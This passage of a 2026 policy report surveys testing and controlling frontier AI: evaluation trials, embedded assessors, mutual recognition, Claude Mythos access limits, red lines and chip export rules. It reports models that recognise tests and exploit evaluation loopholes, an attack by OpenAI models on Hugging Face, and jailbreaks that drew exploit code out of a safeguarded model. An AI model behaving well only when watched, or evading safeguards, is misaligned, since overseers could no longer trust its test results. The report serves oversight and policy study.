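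Researchers have since run a similar test with safe materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were given eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that represent the skills needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

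Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The models seemed to help a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

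This is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but weak evidence that they had no effect. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

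The trial is also out of date. The newest models participants could use were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, in the last weeks of the study. Developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A protocol could hardly require such a trial for every model, because eight weeks in the laboratory is longer than the time between Heron-3's declaration and its release. Institutes could run one every year or so on a leading model and use the result to interpret quicker tests. If novices still failed with a model that scored very well on written questions, the institutes would know that those questions overstate the danger. If novices started to succeed, the institutes could treat models with similar scores as dangerous without waiting for another trial.

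### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in much the same way when customers use it, which has become less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document in which the company describes the model and its test results. The card also records more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated.

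A model that recognises a test might follow the rules only while it is being watched. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave after release, though bad behaviour is still informative. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, but a model may notice details that they miss. They can also study its written reasoning or internal activity for signs that it recognised the test, which requires more than black-box access. Another approach is to read records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, which avoids staging a test but is possible only if the company already uses the model.

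### Who should do the testing?

| Tester | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best and already has full access | Loses money if it finds a serious danger |
| A private auditor | Can specialise and take on many models | May depend on developers for income or access |
| The home state's institute | Can have legal powers and staff with security clearance | May favour a national company |
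| A foreign institute | Has little reason to overlook faults | May pass secrets to the developer's competitors |
| An international body | Can apply the same standard to all parties | Needs experts, money and access that states may not grant |

Some developers say they can get better performance out of a model because they know it well, which matters when the aim is to find the most it can do. But they have an obvious conflict of interest when they test their own models. Having competitors test them too would partly address this. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that no single research team can explore every useful test. American and Chinese companies would probably have to limit themselves to black-box testing of each other's models.

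Stein and others, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, would divide testing by sensitivity. Private auditors, which governments could accredit, would run the many standard tests that need only black-box access. Public bodies whose staff have security clearances would examine the most serious risks. This division makes sense because no institute is likely to have enough people for every test, and few states would let a private firm hold test questions about making nerve agents.

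### Assessors inside the companies

In 2026 two leading developers began letting outsiders work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety information because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, Anthropic lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received workspace and company equipment.

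On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, included about fifteen staff interviews, and received no payment from Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

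METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to say when redactions affected its conclusions, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing. But a foreign government could not check METR's estimate and would have to decide how far to trust METR.

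OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited subject:

- Apollo Research, a testing organisation, is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
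- Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives it six weeks on site.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The terms restrict what the assessors can publish. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's account of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

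OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot may satisfy OpenAI's separate promise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

That accord, which uses "super intelligence" to mean any kind of AI, is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. One is to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until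 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that embedded evaluators cannot restrain a company, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges is right about authority, and a protocol shouldn't treat evaluators invited by a company as inspectors. They can still tell governments things that nobody outside the company would otherwise know, including that it is withholding evidence. A state could keep this benefit by placing its own institute's staff in the company, with legal authority that the company can't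 withdraw.

### Mutual recognition

The United States would be unlikely to give a Chinese institute the weights of an American model, and China would be just as wary of sharing its own models' weights. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect institutes to need mutual recognition, where each state tests its own developers' models by a shared method and the others accept the results. State A's institute would test Heron-3, and State B would let Northlake sell it there without repeating the most sensitive tests. States without an institute could rely on a regional one.

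This only works if two institutes would get roughly the same result for the same model. A network of institutes, started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has been finding out how hard that is. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members began by running tests on the same model and comparing their methods. They also used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well the tools could work together.

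The second exercise, in early 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The members learned from both exercises that small changes in method can have a large effect on results.

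The third and largest exercise tested agents, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its design. One part, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges, and people checked the judges' decisions. The agents behaved safely much less often than the chatbots in the earlier exercise. Their best pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%, compared with about 99% for the chatbots, although the models and topics also differed.

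The AI judges' errors matter more for mutual recognition. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and both were too lenient in most languages. An institute that relied on an AI judge could therefore pass a model that another institute's human reviewers would fail.

Britain led the other part, on cyberattacks. The institutes agreed on a common setup of ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied it. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference to these two models' results. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so some failures may not reflect the models' abilities.

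In July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping records. It is a reasonable basis for a shared method, but it does not oblige any member to accept another's results. CAISI (2026) has also said it will use the network to advocate for American interests.

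Before two states relied on each other's test results, their institutes could test the same open-weight model separately and compare scores. They would have to explain any differences, and could repeat the exercise every year with a newer model. Each institute could also run black-box tests on the other side's released models, because anyone with an account can do so. These tests would show whether the other institute had approved obviously weak safeguards, but they would not reveal a hidden ability. The parties would still need a way to verify that the model a developer releases is the one the institute tested.

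The United States and China are further from this point, since neither has confirmed even the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. An American institute would need to know which of these could represent the government.

### Sharing the method but not the weapon

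A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains some of the knowledge it tests for. Giving the questions and answers to another government might do more harm than the model would. Publishing them would also make the test unreliable, because developers could end up training models on the answers.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute's approach is to share a test's purpose and method but withhold the sensitive material. That material includes questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack data and working methods for bypassing safeguards. For example, two states could agree that a biology test must have 200 questions that specialists find hard, and that a model gets ten attempts at each. Each state would then write its own questions in secret. To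 check whether the two sets were equally difficult, each state's institute could run its own set on the same open-weight model and share only the total score.

Institutes can also test for dangerous skills using harmless substitutes. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues produced a virus that laboratories use routinely and that is not known to cause disease, but the skills are similar to those needed to produce a dangerous one. Institutes can publish more detail about such a test than about one involving a dangerous virus. For cyberattacks, they can use a copy of a network containing flaws that software makers have already fixed.

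Test questions about nuclear weapons would be the hardest to share. The NPT forbids the states that have these weapons from helping others to make them, so an international body with staff from many countries could not safely hold detailed questions. The nuclear-armed states would have to run those tests themselves and tell the others only the result.

### Models that a company never releases

Testing a model just before release comes too late to prevent problems that arise while the company is developing it or using it internally. By its release date, Heron-3 would already have spent almost fifteen weeks helping Northlake's staff build its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining the finished model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because the attack arose much earlier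 in development.

OpenAI afterwards tightened the controls on its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover the models it has released, but they cover internal models only in some cases.

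Outside organizations can test companies' internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. All four companies took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered one month.

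A protocol could require tests when a company starts using a model internally, as well as when it releases the model. The tests for internal use would be different, because the company's own staff are less likely than strangers to want a weapon. Testers would check whether the model could escape its test environment or evade monitoring, and whether anyone would notice. They would also need to examine the company's procedures, much as IAEA visitors to nuclear sites read documents and interview staff about their attitudes to safety.

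Developers would object, with good reason, that they produce many versions of a model in training and can't wait weeks for a full test and approval of each. A lighter rule could require the developer to run a short set of automated tests at fixed points in training, and to call in the institute when a score passed an agreed level or before the model got access to the company's code or the internet. Governments would still rely on the company to report that the model exists.

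## What limits could apply to models that can help with weapons or cyberattacks?

Once tests show that a model could help an attacker, governments must decide what its developer may do with it. Withholding the model from everyone is seldom best, because defenders want the same abilities.

### Why one ability serves both attack and defence

Security teams look for flaws in software to repair them, while criminals look for the same flaws to break in. Both write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Defenders do this to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that a model's skill at exploits helps defenders by reducing false alarms. A developer therefore can't remove the skills that attackers use without also removing skills that defenders use.

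Biology has the same problem. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The models did better than specialised software, without special training for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Giving defenders a model before everyone else makes more sense for cybersecurity than for biology. A software maker can often repair a flaw within days, and the repair protects everyone who installs it. A new vaccine takes months at best and works against only one disease or a few related ones. Even in cybersecurity, though, models now find flaws faster than people can confirm and repair them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

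### Six limits, from mild to strict

| Limit | What it requires | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The developer blocks dangerous requests and watches for misuse | Honest users lose some help, and some tricks still work |
| Identity checks | Users prove who they are before they get sensitive help | Criminals can take over a checked account |
| Vetted users only | The developer or a government approves each user | Defenders left out are more exposed |
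| Security for weights | The developer protects the model from theft, to an agreed standard | High cost; may not stop a leading intelligence service |
| No open release above a capability level | The developer keeps the weights private | Users depend on the developer and its government |
| Bans | Nobody may use AI in a certain way, or build a system that behaves in a certain way | Hard to define and check |

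Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers, do much of the blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. As a result, someone who finds a small gap in what the classifiers block usually reaches only harmless material.

This margin means that classifiers also interrupt harmless sessions. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and a classifier steps in during 5% of sessions, it would interrupt about 500 sessions to catch one attacker. Anthropic reduces the annoyance by passing blocked requests to a weaker model, so most of those users still get an answer.

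Identity checks let a developer loosen the filter for people with a good reason. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

- Defense Access is open to individuals who show a government photo ID, as well as to organisations. It covers work such as analysing malicious software.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security. They must run background checks and can have up to 75 users.
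- Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier. In most cases, it also keeps records of use to check for misuse by people it has approved.

These limits don't help if somebody steals the model's weights, so a protocol that relies on vetted access also needs a security standard for the weights. If the invented developer Northlake AI might not be able to keep out a foreign state, its security would be too weak for a model with strong hacking skills. A rival could also copy some of the model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

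### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

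Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, and wanted defenders to fix as much as possible first. It gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this approach "differential access".

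Some critics suspected that claims about Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were hype. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. But Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

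In a June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to write exploits. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI still concluded that if such abilities became widely available, software makers would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. That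 supports a temporary restriction, even if Anthropic's announcement made the advance in finding flaws sound clearer than it was.

Companies outside the first group soon wanted the model. Within ten days Anthropic was planning to include British banks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026), and Indian payment companies were asking for early access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

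Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public a week later, nine weeks after the first announcement. This model, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers that redirected most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave approved defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards turned off.

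Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for a reward. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic disclosed that Britain's institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

The public release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to end access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

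The government had learned that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the fact that the government lifted the order suggests that officials came to see the danger as manageable. Fortune (2026) reported that they cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

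The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon method would score low on the first point. A protocol would need a scale like this, or any government could cut off other countries' users over a minor fault.

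### Whose defenders would get access?

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. In May, the US government was restricting access abroad while its own Treasury asked to use the model, according to The Next Web. Payment Expert (2026) reported that OpenAI offered European banks GPT-5.5 as a substitute. The European Union negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency in early June, and the American order came within days. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says more than 100 American and allied experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order.

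An international version of the practice would need at least four rules. The first would set the test result above which a developer must restrict a model, and the second would define who qualifies for access. The third would set a date or condition for ending the restriction, since the head start loses its value once other developers catch up. The fourth would require the parties to give notice before cutting off another country's defenders, except in an emergency.

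Qualification is the hardest of these to agree on. Anthropic gave priority to organisations where it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it disadvantages small countries. An attack on the only electricity company in a country of two million people could be a national disaster while affecting far fewer than 100 million people. A treaty could instead let each party nominate a fixed number of organisations, such as its main power, water and hospital operators.

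Anthropic also considers whether an applicant's government could force the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. These criteria are reasonable for a company, but they would probably exclude most applicants in China, where the law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. A company applying them worldwide also makes judgements that diplomats normally make, such as which of two rival governments to treat as legitimate.

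The United States is very unlikely to give China's power companies a tool that could find flaws in American power stations. But the two countries run much of the same software, so they could share repairs. Repairing a flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, protects Chinese servers as well as American ones. A protocol could require vetted users to report such flaws to the software's maintainers, who would release the repair to everyone at once. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, and governments could fund the same work. Shared repairs would not protect software that only one country uses, so China would have to use its own models to find flaws in software that only it runs.

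A German Marshall Fund paper proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they become public. It argues that the existing multilateral export control regimes probably could not do this, because they need consensus and update their lists slowly.

### Should there be a limit on open-weight models?

Staged access only works while the developer controls the model. After receiving the American order, Anthropic shut down both models and restored Fable 5 with a better classifier less than three weeks later. A developer that had published the weights could not recall the copies to shut them down or add a better classifier, and it would not know who was misusing them.

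The June shutdown is also a good argument for open weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can't lose it overnight because a foreign government changes its policy. It can also keep patients' data on site and adapt the model to its own language and software. Researchers can study the weights without asking a company's permission, and developers in poorer countries can build on a model they could never afford to train. According to the German Marshall Fund's analysis, the episode strengthened the political case for European alternatives, such as those from France's Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models.

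In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones. The gap is roughly seven months, going by Finke's estimate of the American lead over China, so an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due around November 2026. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), possibly without safeguards. An open equivalent may take longer, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in writing exploits. According to the German Marshall Fund analysis, Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, though they reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does.

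Because open models lag behind closed ones, a dangerous ability is likely to appear first in a model that its developer can still withdraw. A protocol could use this delay by requiring that, once a closed model passes an agreed level of cybersecurity ability, the parties hold back open models with the same ability until defenders have had, say, six months to fix vulnerabilities. Developers of open models would find this much easier to accept than a permanent ban.

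In biology, six months would achieve much less. Developers might do better to leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that a user who removes the model's refusals can get little of it. That is much harder in cybersecurity, because hacking skills can come from general strength in programming and reasoning, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview's did.

Supporters of open models argue that a rule should count only the extra danger, meaning what an attacker could do with the new model but not with existing tools. That is fair, and it is also the first point in Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks. Many open models would pass this test. According to Epoch AI, a startup called AISLE found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

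Once one developer openly releases a model that can write advanced exploits, a second such model adds almost no danger, so the least careful developer effectively sets the limit for all the others. For the same reason, an American rule on its own would mainly push users towards Chinese models. A limit on open release needs China's agreement more than any other measure in this section, and China's developers would give up the most.

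### What the red-line proposals would ban

A red line is a prohibition that applies regardless of the benefits. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), an open letter led by Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has also signed. The letter gives examples of possible red lines but does not endorse any of them.

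The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for both national regulation and international cooperation to enforce them.

| Prohibition | Listed by | Could someone test for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Global Call | Clear rule, but outsiders can't inspect command systems |
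| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Global Call | Not until states define "meaningful" |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Global Call | Partly; "mass" needs a definition |
| AI that poses as a person | Global Call | Yes, by using the service |
| Sexual abuse images of children; manipulation of minors | Global Call | Yes for images; manipulation is harder to define |
| Manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion | Global Call | Experiments could compare a model with human experts |
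| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Both | Partly, through trials with harmless substitutes |
| Cyberattacks | Both, in different words | Yes, on simulated networks |
| Copying or improving itself without human approval | Both | Yes for copying; "improving" is vaguer |
| Systems that people cannot shut down | Global Call | Partly; a system may behave differently in a test |
| Unduly increasing its own power | International Dialogues | No; "unduly" has no agreed meaning |
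| Misleading developers or regulators about these dangers | International Dialogues | Hard, because successful deception hides the evidence |

The wording of the two cyberattack red lines affects which systems they would prohibit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* example would ban the *uncontrolled release* of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, so it would still allow a scheme like Project Glasswing. Under the scientists' version, no AI system should *be able* to carry out by itself a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss. Britain's institute found that Mythos Preview could complete one of its simulated network attacks from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done even once. A government could reasonably conclude that the scientists' version bans the model altogether, including for defenders.

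Bans on abilities are easier to check than bans on uses, because an institute can test the model without having to catch anyone breaking the rule. But they take the ability away from people who would use it well. For cybersecurity, the Global Call's wording is the better starting point if the protocol defines "uncontrolled", for example as release without vetting or agreed safeguards. A ban on the ability is easier to defend for self-copying, because few civilian uses require a model to copy itself without a person's approval.

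By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the Global Call asked for and were not close to one. In September, UN human rights chief Volker Türk called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, at the General Assembly, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Trump rejected any such scheme at the same session (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*).

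On 24 November, Guterres asked countries to develop the framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That deadline would fall almost eleven months after the Global Call's. The framework could also manage risks without prohibiting anything. The line on nuclear launches has the best chance of becoming binding, because the United States and China have both accepted human control over nuclear weapons since 2024.

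## How could an agreement control the trade in AI chips and model weights?

Trade controls restrict the chips a developer needs for training, so they act earlier than limits on finished models, which don't stop a rival state from training its own.

AI chips are expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of those in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips also have to be physically shipped across borders, where customs officers can stop them.

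A state can act alone and refuse to sell chips to a rival to keep it behind, as the United States does with China. States can also agree on rules that bind them all, such as recording every large sale and selling only to buyers who accept inspections. These rules are meant to reassure each party that the others have no secret projects. The draft treaty combines the two approaches. The United States and China would track chips on their own territory, and the parties would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Similarly, NPT members may supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards.

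### How an export licence works

In the United States, a company that wants to export a controlled chip applies for a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the procedure for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China.

The exporter starts with the chip's speed, which BIS measures as "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers processed. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The January 2026 rule covers chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and stay within a limit on how fast they can move data to and from memory. The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, is within both limits, but Nvidia's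 newer B200 exceeds them.

The exporter must then certify that total shipments of that chip to China and Macau don't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and that the sale won't delay American orders. It must also certify that the buyer screens its own customers and that an independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment. Finally, it must list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

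Finally, officials from BIS and other agencies decide on the application. Most applications to sell advanced chips to China face a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse them by default. The January rule moved the H200 to "case-by-case review", in which officials weigh each application on its merits.

Governments coordinate some of their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 states that dates from 1996. Members set the lists of weapons and dual-use goods by consensus, but each writes them into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Members also notify each other of certain sales they have refused, so that others know about suspicious buyers.

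The Wassenaar Arrangement would be a poor forum for an AI protocol. China is not a member, and Russia, which is, can block any change. The American limits on AI chips are national rules that go beyond the Wassenaar list. The United States has had to persuade allies one at a time to adopt matching controls, and one bill in the Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. A protocol could still use Wassenaar's method, in which members agree on a common list and each country issues its own licences.

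### American chip rules for China

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since expanded the controls, though not steadily. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Trump imposed a 25% tariff the day after BIS released the January rule. The tariff applies to H200s that pass through the United States for testing, so the government takes a share of the sales.

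Few H200 chips reached China at first. By May BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy them, but none had received any. Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) reports that Greer said that month that China would decide whether the purchases went ahead. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped. ByteDance and Tencent got the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

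Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the H100 price in the draft treaty, about $31,000 each, that would be fewer than 80,000 chips. Licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show that BIS had approved over 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to China. The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies.

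Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

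The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules on rented computing on 16 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

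"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of full speed, they would perform 10^24 operations in about 39 days, but would need over a year for 10^25 and more than ten years for 10^26. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies train mid-sized models abroad without a licence, but not frontier ones. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

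None of these rules has been part of the US–China talks on AI. Greer said in both May and September that the two sides had not discussed chip controls. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent spoke before the September talks of discussing "shared risks". Pao (2026) reported in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* that a dispute over the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had nevertheless added to uncertainty about the summit.

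### The short-lived rule on model weights

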